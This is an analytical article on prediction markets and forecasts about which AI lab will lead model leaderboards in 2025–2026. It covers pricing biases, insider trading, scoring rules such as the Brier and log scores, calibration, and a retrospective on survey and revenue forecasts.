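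Traders also have to leave their money on the platform until a contract settles. In mid-May, someone who was certain that Meta would not finish the year in first place could pay 98 cents for a "No" contract and collect a dollar seven and a half months later, a return of about 3.3% a year. If a savings account paid 4%, the trade wouldn't be worth making, and Meta's price could stay at 2 to 4 cents even if every trader thought its chance was zero. A week before the end of March, Anthropic held the top two places, but its price was 97%. PredictMarketCap attributes the missing 3% partly to the risk of a new release and partly to the poor return on buying at 97 cents.

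Unlikely outcomes may also be overpriced because bettors in many markets pay too much for long shots. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Contracts bought below 10 cents and held to settlement lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, while those bought at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar. With a 19.3% loss, a 5-cent contract wins about 4% of the time.

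The result is uncertain because the 95% interval for the 19.3-cent loss includes zero. Long shots lose only 6.3% when every contract is weighted equally, and they gain 4.1% when every event is weighted equally, regardless of how many contracts it has. The losses are concentrated in events that have many contracts or attract a lot of long-shot money. The findings for the technology category also depend on the weighting. The bias also appears in markets without reported fees, so fees can't be the whole explanation.

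Long shots tend to do badly in events with many contracts, such as best-model markets. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* lists 15 contracts for November 2025. Mistral's had the most trading, at $2.7 million, over three times as much as Google's, although Google won and Mistral was never close. This volume doesn't show that traders believed in Mistral, because every trade has a seller as well as a buyer.

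Pricing errors may also depend on the time left until settlement. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found that traders overpriced long shots mainly when settlement was far off. In the last 12 hours, the larger error was overpricing favourites. Temperatures and AI releases have little in common, but this evidence and the savings-account argument both give some reason to suspect that a price of 3 cents in a year-end market is too high.

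### When several companies can win

Kalshi also has a contract on which companies will have a top-ranked model at any time in 2026. Several companies can win by reaching the top at different times, so the prices need not add up to 100%. Octagon AI (2026) lists last-trade prices in early March of 61% for OpenAI, 54% for xAI, 20% for DeepSeek, and between 0% and 14% for nine others, for a total of 216%.

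The sum of the probabilities is the number of companies that traders expected to win, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Counting Google and Anthropic, whose contracts had already settled Yes on 2 January and 7 February, the prices implied that about 4.2 companies would hold first place at some point in the year. This looks high in hindsight, since only Google and Anthropic finished any month from January to October in first place, although another lab could have led briefly between month-ends. Overpricing can also last longer in this contract because all the companies might win, so a trader who thinks the total is too high can't lock in a profit by selling the whole set.

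The market price for a company to lead at any time this year should never be lower than the price for it to lead on the last day of the year, and it can be much higher. In late January, Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that displays such markets, showed a 24% chance that Grok would be the best AI at the end of 2026 and a 65% chance that xAI would have a top-ranked model at some point in the year. A headline that reported either number as "xAI's chance of having the best model" would be accurate but would mislead most readers because it leaves out the time frame.

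### The 2025 market

In November 2024, Kalshi opened a market on which AI model would be best at the end of 2025, with OpenAI as the clear favourite, according to Kubinec's *Prediction markets*, a newsletter written in late December 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and in a separate market the chance that a Chinese model would take first place rose above 40%. By late December it had fallen to about 2%.

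For two weeks in March, after releasing Grok 3, xAI was the favourite to lead at the end of the year, at 35%, ahead of OpenAI and Google. Its price later fell below Google's and moved almost in step with OpenAI's for the rest of the year.

Google's price rose gradually, long before the company released Gemini 3 in November. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already winning the monthly contracts by August, so the early rise did not require remarkable foresight. After the release, Google's price jumped above 91%, and the December contracts settled for Google on both platforms.

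The market had at least three favourites in 14 months, and the first two lost. xAI's loss doesn't mean its 35% price was wrong, but the history shows how little traders knew early in the year about who would lead at the end.

### The 2026 markets

In late December 2025, Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance for the end of June. Google won January. On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and the next day Anthropic's price in Kalshi's any-time contract rose from 43 to 85 cents. Anthropic then won every month until September, including March and June, for which traders had favoured Google. Accrue's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of February* shows how far opinion moved within one contract, in which traders bought Anthropic at average prices from 4.4 to 98.4 cents.

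DeFi Rate has the settled results.

| Month | Winner on Polymarket | Winning model on Kalshi | Polymarket volume per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $2.9–7.5 million |
| November 2025–January 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | $7.5–36.3 million |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $11.9–22.5 million |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | None of those listed | $8.2 million |
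| August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $3.3 million |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | None of those listed | $4.2 million |
| October 2026 | Google | None of those listed | $4.2 million |

During Anthropic's run, traders were nearly certain it would win contracts close to settlement but less sure it would lead at the end of the year. On 24 March they gave Anthropic a 97% chance for that month but 48% on Kalshi for the end of the year, with Google at 26%, OpenAI at 14% and xAI at 11%. Late in April it had a 91% chance of winning that month, according to Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1600 Coding Arena Score by December 31*. In mid-June it had a 92% chance for the end of June, according to Struct's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model for coding on March 31*. Anthropic's year-end price rose to 58% in May. In late July its rivals' thinly traded year-end contracts added up to about 26%,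 leaving at most 74% for Anthropic.

On 27 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which went to the top of Arena with 1,509 points (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*). The release came late in the month, which may explain why no model on Kalshi's September list won. The same day, *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) reported Polymarket prices that implied a 75% chance of Anthropic leading at the end of the year and an 8% chance of Google leading at the end of October. Four days later Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 1,525. By 13 October, 商傳媒 reported a 70% chance of Google winning that month, which it did.

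With six days left in November, Google was priced at 97.25% to lead that month, and it still led Arena in the month's last full week. On 1 December DeFi Rate listed no December price for either platform, though a week earlier Gemini 4 Carbon was the favourite in Kalshi's December market. The latest available year-end price is therefore the 75% for Anthropic, which predates every Gemini 4 model. In mid-November Google's best model led Anthropic's by 19 points, according to IT之家, so a price set today would almost certainly favour Google.

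### Do traders just back the current leader?

These histories suggest that prices move after releases and that traders favour the current leader when the deadline is distant. For distant deadlines, the lab leading at the time was the favourite in every case with a known price. This was true of the market for the end of 2025, both when it opened and after Grok 3's release, and of all seven longer-dated prices from late December 2025 onwards.

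But favouring the leader is only a mistake if leads tend to end sooner than the prices imply. The 15 settled months contain 14 steps from one month to the next, and the winner changed in two of them, or one in seven. Suppose that the lead passes back and forth between two labs, with a one in seven chance of changing hands each month. Today's leader is in front after n months if the lead has changed an even number of times, and the probability of that is:

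1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2/7)^n

| Date of price | Settles at end of | Months ahead | Leader's price | Two-lab rule | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | March 2026 | 3 | Google 74% | 68% | Anthropic |
| Late December 2025 | June 2026 | 6 | Google 65% | 57% | Anthropic |
| 24 January 2026 | December 2026 | 11 | Google 51% | 51% | Open |
| 24 March 2026 | June 2026 | 3 | Anthropic 57% | 68% | Anthropic |
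| 24 March 2026 | December 2026 | 9 | Anthropic 48% | 52% | Open |
| Mid-May 2026 | December 2026 | 7.5 | Anthropic 58% | 54% | Open |
| 27 September 2026 | December 2026 | 3 | Anthropic 75% | 68% | Open |

All the prices are within 11 points of the rule. Traders therefore seem to have expected the leader to change about as often as it did, without knowing when. The rule is crude and uses hindsight. Two changes are far too few to measure a rate, and a third serious competitor would lower the leader's chances in long-range forecasts. In March, traders gave OpenAI and xAI a combined 25% chance of leading at the end of the year, and neither won any of the 15 months.

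Another test compares each month's winner with the winner six months earlier. The same company won both times in two of the nine months where this comparison is possible. That makes a price of 65% at six months look much too high, but all seven mismatches come from the same two changes of leader.

The first half of the claim is true of both changes. Four days before Google released the winning model, traders gave the company an 8% chance of leading in October. But prices that jump on news aren't irrational. If traders already expect a release, the news is how well the model scores, which they can't trade on until somebody has seen it.

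Traders do account for releases they expect. On 24 March, they gave OpenAI a 0.3% chance of leading at the end of that month but a 28% chance of leading at the end of June. They put the chance of GPT-5.5 being released by then at 89%. It came out in the spring, but OpenAI still didn't lead at the end of any month. Traders were right about the release but too optimistic about its effect, which is harder to predict.

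Because Google led at the end of November, the two-lab rule puts its chance of leading at the end of December at about 86%. The rule doesn't account for the size of Google's lead or anything known about upcoming releases.

An article in Asterisk doubts that these markets are worth consulting at all. It argues that weekly contracts are too short to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation, and that experts don't consider Arena a credible measure. In its analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, more trading went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, so the large sums in monthly contracts don't guarantee accurate prices. The writer's company sells AI forecasts, which compete with these markets, but his criticism of the short deadlines is fair, because a company about to sign a two-year contract learns very little from a 97% price for next Monday.

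### Traders against a panel

In late August, Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of leading LiveBench's coding ranking on 31 December, while an eight-member panel gave it 35%, just behind OpenAI.

It isn't clear who was on the panel. 商傳媒 calls it an "AI評審團", or "AI jury", and explains the term as a group of experts from different fields, but doesn't name any members or organisation. The phrase could also mean a jury of AI models, which is plausible because nine days earlier the outlet had published a story about three AI models' predictions of Japan's most valuable company. Without names or a track record, the panel's forecast deserves less weight than "eight experts" suggests.

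Claude Fable 5 led the ranking with 85.99 points, and OpenAI had four of the top six places, with a best score of 83.94. Seven of the panel's eight members thought the biggest factor was that OpenAI had not yet released a GPT-5.6 model under Codex, its coding brand. The panel expected the duration of the two-point gap to depend on when new models were released. The traders' price had barely moved since June, when Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* showed Anthropic at 62%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 6%.

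Some of the disagreement could come from companies without a contract. The panel gave a 9.5% chance that one of them would finish first, in which case all nine Kalshi contracts would pay nothing. A model from Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was already fifth. If the traders had overlooked this possibility, correcting for it would lower Anthropic's chance from 60% to about 54%. The remaining 19-point gap is a real difference of opinion about how long Anthropic's lead would last.

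### Trading on inside knowledge

Staff at a lab know when it will release a model and often how good the model is, so they could easily profit from these contracts. The evidence that they trade on this knowledge is mostly circumstantial. Kubinec describes a group of accounts that made over $10,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025, which led to suspicions of a leak. He doubts there was one, because few people would risk a job at OpenAI for a share of such a small sum.

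A stronger case of suspected insider trading involves contracts on which people and topics would rank highest in Google's search data. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that one trader got 22 of 23 right and made $1 million, and concludes that the trader must work at Google or have access to someone who does. However, these contracts were about search rankings, not AI models.

A sudden jump in price is poor evidence of a leak. In March, the contract on DeepSeek releasing V4 by the end of the month reportedly rose 36 points in a day, and PredictMarketCap thought traders had noticed something before the press did, but V4 didn't come out until April.

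Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for everyone who only reads the prices. Suppose a Google employee had known on 27 September that Argon would be released in four days and would beat Claude. Google contracts cost 8 cents each and were going to pay a dollar. If the employee had bought them until they were no longer underpriced, Google's probability would have risen and the public would have learned indirectly what was coming.

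That week's price is also evidence about how much insider trading takes place. If many insiders had been trading heavily, Google's price would probably have been higher than 8%. Either they didn't trade, they bet too little to move the price, or they didn't expect Argon to win. In each case, the public didn't benefit from what Google's staff knew.

The argument has two further problems. Ordinary traders who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading or demand a wider gap between bid and ask, which makes the price worse whenever no insider is active. Some insiders can also change the result. Astral Codex Ten describes a contract on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town, which was settled using a research institute's map. Hours before settlement, the map wrongly showed the town as captured. The contract paid out, and the institute later dismissed a staff member. A lab employee who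 can delay a release by two days, or someone able to rig votes on Arena, could similarly change the result of a contract on the leading lab.

The rules for the LiveBench coding contract forbid trading by anyone who works for the ranking's publisher or holds important non-public information, but this is hard to enforce where accounts are anonymous. Google and Anthropic run internal markets where employees can use what they know without breaking such rules, betting play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. Those prices probably contain better information about the next release than Polymarket's do, but outsiders can't see them.

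## Scoring the forecasts against what happened

In late December 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026. But Polymarket and Kalshi both settled their March contracts on Anthropic after checking the leaderboard on the 31st, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026). The traders favored the wrong lab but still gave a 26% chance that Google would lose. A scoring rule combines the stated probability and the outcome into one number, so readers can compare this forecast with others.

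### The Brier score and the log score

The most common rule is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. The traders' forecast for Google scores (0.74 − 0)², or 0.548. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The 136 Metaculus users who answered dschwarz and will_aldred's question about a frontier lab in China gave a probability of 83%. The question resolved Yes, so their forecast scores (0.83 − 1)², or 0.029.

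Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect this score:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by stating p = q. If the errors weren't squared, forecasters could score better by exaggerating. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an average error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an average error of 0.30.

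For a question with several possible winners, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them. *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*, a copy of Polymarket's contract, shows Google at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic at 3.6%. Traders had exchanged only $254,000 of an eventual $16.2 million by then, so the prices probably date from December or January. Anthropic's win gives them this score:

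0.79² + 0.103² + 0.055² + (1 − 0.036)² = 1.57

A forecast that gave each of the four outcomes a 25% chance would have scored 0.75. The worst possible score in this version is 2. When there are only two outcomes, this version gives exactly double the single-event score, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be averaged together.

The log score, −ln(p), uses only the probability p given to the outcome that happened, and lower is again better. The same prices score −ln(0.036), or 3.32, against 1.39 for four equal chances. The log score penalizes near-certainty that proves wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the traders had given Anthropic 0.1% instead of 3.6%, their Brier score would have risen only from 1.57 to 1.64, but their log score would have doubled to 6.9. A forecaster who gives the winner no chance gets an infinite log score. This makes the log score awkward for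 markets, where fees and locked-up money distort the lowest prices most.

Scores also depend on how early the forecast was made, so a fair comparison of two forecasters needs forecasts from the same day. According to DeFi Rate, Polymarket opened March with Anthropic at 54%, Google at 24%, OpenAI at 12% and xAI at 5.5%, which scores 0.29. The Kalshi prices in Solflare's *Best AI in Mar 2026?*, probably from after Anthropic's February release, score 0.16. By March, traders could see Claude Opus 4.6 at the top of the leaderboard, so better scores don't necessarily mean they had become more skilful since January.

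### Calibration and telling cases apart

A calibration curve shows whether a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low. Forecasts are grouped by stated probability, and the curve plots how often the events in each group happened. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. If only 55% of the events a forecaster put at about 70% happened, the point for that group falls below the diagonal.

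A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about world events, 29% of which resolved Yes. Someone who answered 29% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.21 (lower is better), without knowing anything about the events. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134. To do that, it had to give higher probabilities, on average, to the events that happened than to those that didn't, an ability called refinement.

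The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = uncertainty − refinement + calibration error

Uncertainty is the Brier score of a forecaster who gives every event a probability equal to the overall frequency. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen, so the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. A forecaster gives 20 of the events a 90% probability, and 18 of them happen. The forecaster gives the other 80 a 15% probability, and 12 of them happen. The calibration error is zero because both groups match their stated probabilities. The refinement is 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.21 − 0.09, or 0.12.

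On Polymarket, the company that won one month also won the next in 12 of 14 cases (86%). A forecaster who always gave the previous month's winner an 86% chance would have been perfectly calibrated in hindsight, with a Brier score of 0.12. But that forecaster would have missed Anthropic's rise in February and Google's return in October, the two months when a forecast would have been most useful. To do better, a trader has to identify the months when the lead will change.

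### Intervals and bare picks

Neither scoring rule works on an interval alone, because the forecaster hasn't said how likely each date within it is. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the revenue crossover contained the right month, but an interval from 2025 to 2040 would have contained it too. One success also can't show whether the forecaster's intervals contain the answer 90% of the time or 50% of the time. Checking that requires many intervals and a measure of coverage, the share of them that contained the actual outcome.

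Statisticians have an interval score, which adds the interval's width to a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The score is useful for comparing two people's forecasts of the same quantity, but it can't combine an interval in months with one in billions of dollars unless someone decides how many months should count as much as a billion dollars.

A prediction without a probability can only be scored on whether it came true. State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that is good depends on how hard the predictions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that getting every question right is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise. One of State of AI Report's hits was that Nvidia's challengers would fail to weaken its position, which was a much safer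 prediction than a Chinese lab taking first place on a leaderboard.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of a series of independent events whose true chance is 70%. An observer who wants an 80% chance of noticing the error, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, needs this many events:

n = (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 180

If the true chance of each event were 60%, about 108 of the 180 would happen on average, and the chance of 121 or more would be about 3%. If it were 70%, the average would be 126, and the chance of 121 or more would be about 80%.

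Polymarket settles 12 month-end contracts on the leading company each year, so 180 of them would take 15 years. Collecting the equivalent of 180 independent results would take even longer, because the months aren't independent. In DeFi Rate's table of results, only four models account for the 12 months in which a listed model won. Claude Opus 4.6 won five months in a row on Kalshi, so a trader who judged it correctly in February would have looked right until June.

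By a standard formula, if every pair of n forecasts has a correlation of r, they contain roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent forecasts. With 12 contracts and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but any plausible correlation gives far fewer than 12.

General forecasting tournaments have more questions, but their rankings are still unstable. The Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions a season. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two of the top ten finishers in spring 2026 were also in the top ten partway through the summer.

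Bosse and colleagues have shown that automation can produce enough questions, but none of the 12 topics in their set is competition between AI labs. A good score on court cases and hurricanes is some evidence of general forecasting skill, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can predict the next model release.

### The settled forecasts

The table lists forecasts with known outcomes about who would lead or catch up. For each forecast that includes a probability, the table shows the single-event Brier score for the event forecast.

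| Date of forecast | Method | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Pick, State of AI Report | Anthropic becomes a "third pole" of research within a year | Not by 2022 | Wrong |
| 2023 | Crowd, Metaculus | 85%: frontier lab in a non-democracy before 2026 | Yes | 0.023 |
| 2023–24 | Crowd, Metaculus | 83%: frontier lab in China before 2026 | Yes | 0.029 |
| March 2025 | Market, Kalshi | 35%: xAI leads at the end of 2025 | Google led | 0.123 |
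| August 2025 | Market, Polymarket | 73%: OpenAI leads at the end of August | Google led | 0.533 |
| 2025 | Pick, State of AI Report | A Chinese lab leads a major leaderboard within a year | First in web development | Right, by its own grading |
| November 2025 | Market, Kalshi | 91%: Google leads at the end of 2025 | Google led | 0.008 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic could pass OpenAI in revenue within a year | Passed by April | Right, but no probability |
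| December 2025 | Market, Polymarket | 74%: Google leads at the end of March | Anthropic led | 0.548 |
| December 2025 | Market, Polymarket | 65%: Google leads at the end of June | Anthropic led | 0.423 |
| Early 2026 | Trend, Epoch AI | Revenue crossover in August 2026 (February 2026 to April 2027) | By April | Interval right, central date four months late |
| Start of March 2026 | Market, Polymarket | 54%: Anthropic leads at the end of March | Anthropic led | 0.212 |
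| 24 March 2026 | Market, Polymarket | 97%: Anthropic leads at the end of March | Anthropic led | 0.001 |
| 24 March 2026 | Market, Polymarket | 56.7%: Anthropic leads at the end of June | Anthropic led | 0.187 |
| Late April 2026 | Market, Polymarket | 91%: Anthropic leads at the end of April | Anthropic led | 0.008 |
| Mid-June 2026 | Market, Polymarket | 92%: Anthropic leads at the end of June | Anthropic led | 0.006 |
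| 27 September 2026 | Market, Polymarket | 8%: Google leads at the end of October | Google led | 0.846 |
| 13 October 2026 | Market, Polymarket | 70%: Google leads at the end of October | Google led | 0.090 |

The 12 market prices scored 0.25 on average, no better than saying 50% every time. But 50% is a strange guess when there are several serious competitors. Always giving the named company a one in four chance would have scored 0.40, which is worse.

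The average also depends heavily on which prices people recorded. Without the four prices above 90%, it rises to 0.37. If the table had a price for the last week of every month, the average would probably fall close to zero. Some of the worst scores come from prices that made news because they were high, and a losing company's highest price gives the traders their worst score. DeFi Rate mentions OpenAI's 73% because it was the peak of a brief surge in mid-August, before Google retook the lead, and Kubinec mentions xAI's 35% for a similar reason.

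The table also doesn't show that Metaculus' crowd is better at forecasting than the markets. Both Metaculus questions used an easy, compute-based test and were about whether something would happen at some point in a period of more than two years. Traders in the markets had to predict which lab would lead on a particular day.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

There is a larger record of forecasts about AI in general. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to its *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Of the 11 questions, all optional, five were about benchmarks, four about the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its models, one about revenue and one about public opinion.

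Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
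|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

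The median forecast was very accurate on two benchmarks and reasonably accurate on two more. It was much too low on cybersecurity, partly because respondents thought labs would be reluctant to report high scores. Epoch AI later raised the outcome for the OSWorld question from 66.3%, so the coverage figure may be slightly out of date.

The risk questions had a median probability each, so they can have Brier scores. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, about the same as a coin flip. (OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion.)

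The revenue forecasts had the largest error. Few respondents seem to have confused annualized revenue with the year's total, since the survey gave them annualized figures to start from. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the full year.

An outdated baseline explains more of the error. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, which is still too low because revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. In proportional terms, the old baseline and the underestimated growth each account for about half of the error. Epoch AI attributes more of it to growth, because many respondents said they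 assumed revenue would only double or triple.

Better-known forecasters also underestimated revenue. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks but had "completely bombed" the revenue question with a forecast of $17 billion. The Metaculus question *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) had a median forecast of $15.7 billion from seven forecasters. The middle 50% of their forecast range ended at $29.8 billion, just below the outcome. Half of outcomes should fall outside such a range, so the miss was much milder than the median suggests.

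Pooling the results in the last column of the survey table hides a problem. About 78% of all the intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% that should have, because respondents' slight underconfidence about some benchmarks offset their severe overconfidence about revenue. The 58% for revenue is weaker evidence than a sample of 111 people suggests, because they were all forecasting the same number and one surprise could make nearly half of them wrong at once.

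Cotra's next forecast was for combined revenue of $110 billion in December 2026, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together had already reached about $130 billion by the autumn, although they use different accounting methods and this total excludes xAI. Her median will probably be too low again, but this time the outcome should be well within her range.

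### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked back in October over 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

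Forecasters were wrong about revenue again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most people, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems, by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, and if the question resolves Yes, his Brier score on it will be 0.86. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his interval.

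Todd's method is likely to exaggerate forecasters' tendency to guess too low. A forecast for 31 December that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as the real number passes it, which may happen months earlier, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. Most of the errors visible in October will therefore be underestimates. For example, Todd concedes that his own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier labs' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high, but it can't be counted as an error yet. This bias can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, and forecasters in the AI Digest survey, which was scored after its deadline, also underestimated revenue.

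The *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the pace of AI progress but underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measurable quantities in their own scenario had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at least $65 billion a year.

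### Whether misjudging growth means misjudging the leader

A forecaster can misjudge total growth and still correctly predict which lab will lead, because a surprise that speeds up both labs equally doesn't change the date when one overtakes the other. The two errors occur together when the surprise comes mostly from one company.

At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about $5.5 billion in annualized revenue and Anthropic about $0.9 billion. A forecaster who applied the survey's implied 3.4-fold growth to both would have predicted about $3 billion for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Anthropic finished above $9 billion, and the difference accounts for roughly two thirds of the shortfall that remains after correcting the baseline. The same forecaster would also have expected OpenAI to stay ahead indefinitely, because both companies were assigned the same growth rate.

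We don't know whether the survey's respondents thought this way, because AI Digest asked only for the total. Very few people have published forecasts of both the total and the crossover date. The best example is Epoch AI's revenue trends, which implied about $79 billion for the two labs together at the end of July 2026, a quarter less than the $105 billion the labs reported. Anthropic grew much faster than its trend, which made the forecast total too low and the crossover date too late.

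There is even less reason to expect a connection for model quality. A trader betting on the Arena leader needs to know only whose score will be highest, not how high the scores will go. Beliefs about the long-run pace of AI also made little difference on the benchmark questions in the AI Digest survey, where people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later.

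### Which forecasts get scored

People tend to hear about forecasters' successes, often from the forecasters themselves, and those who lose money have less reason to tell a journalist. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is almost 16 doublings in a row. Someone making even bets by coin toss would manage this about once in 65,000 attempts, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the same company's AI came third in the Metaculus Cup in spring and had fallen to 40th partway through the summer.

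People who collect predictions also choose which ones to include. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By mid-August, five of its 12 predictions had settled, and only one of those had come true. Todd looked mostly at numerical forecasts from panels and found that people had expected too little from AI. Both findings can be right, because the predictions that attract the most attention are often the most extreme.

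Fixing the list of questions before anyone knows the answers removes much of this bias. AI Digest did this, and its leaderboard ranks everyone who took part. But people repeat only some of the results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but it includes only staff who agreed to have their names published with their forecasts.
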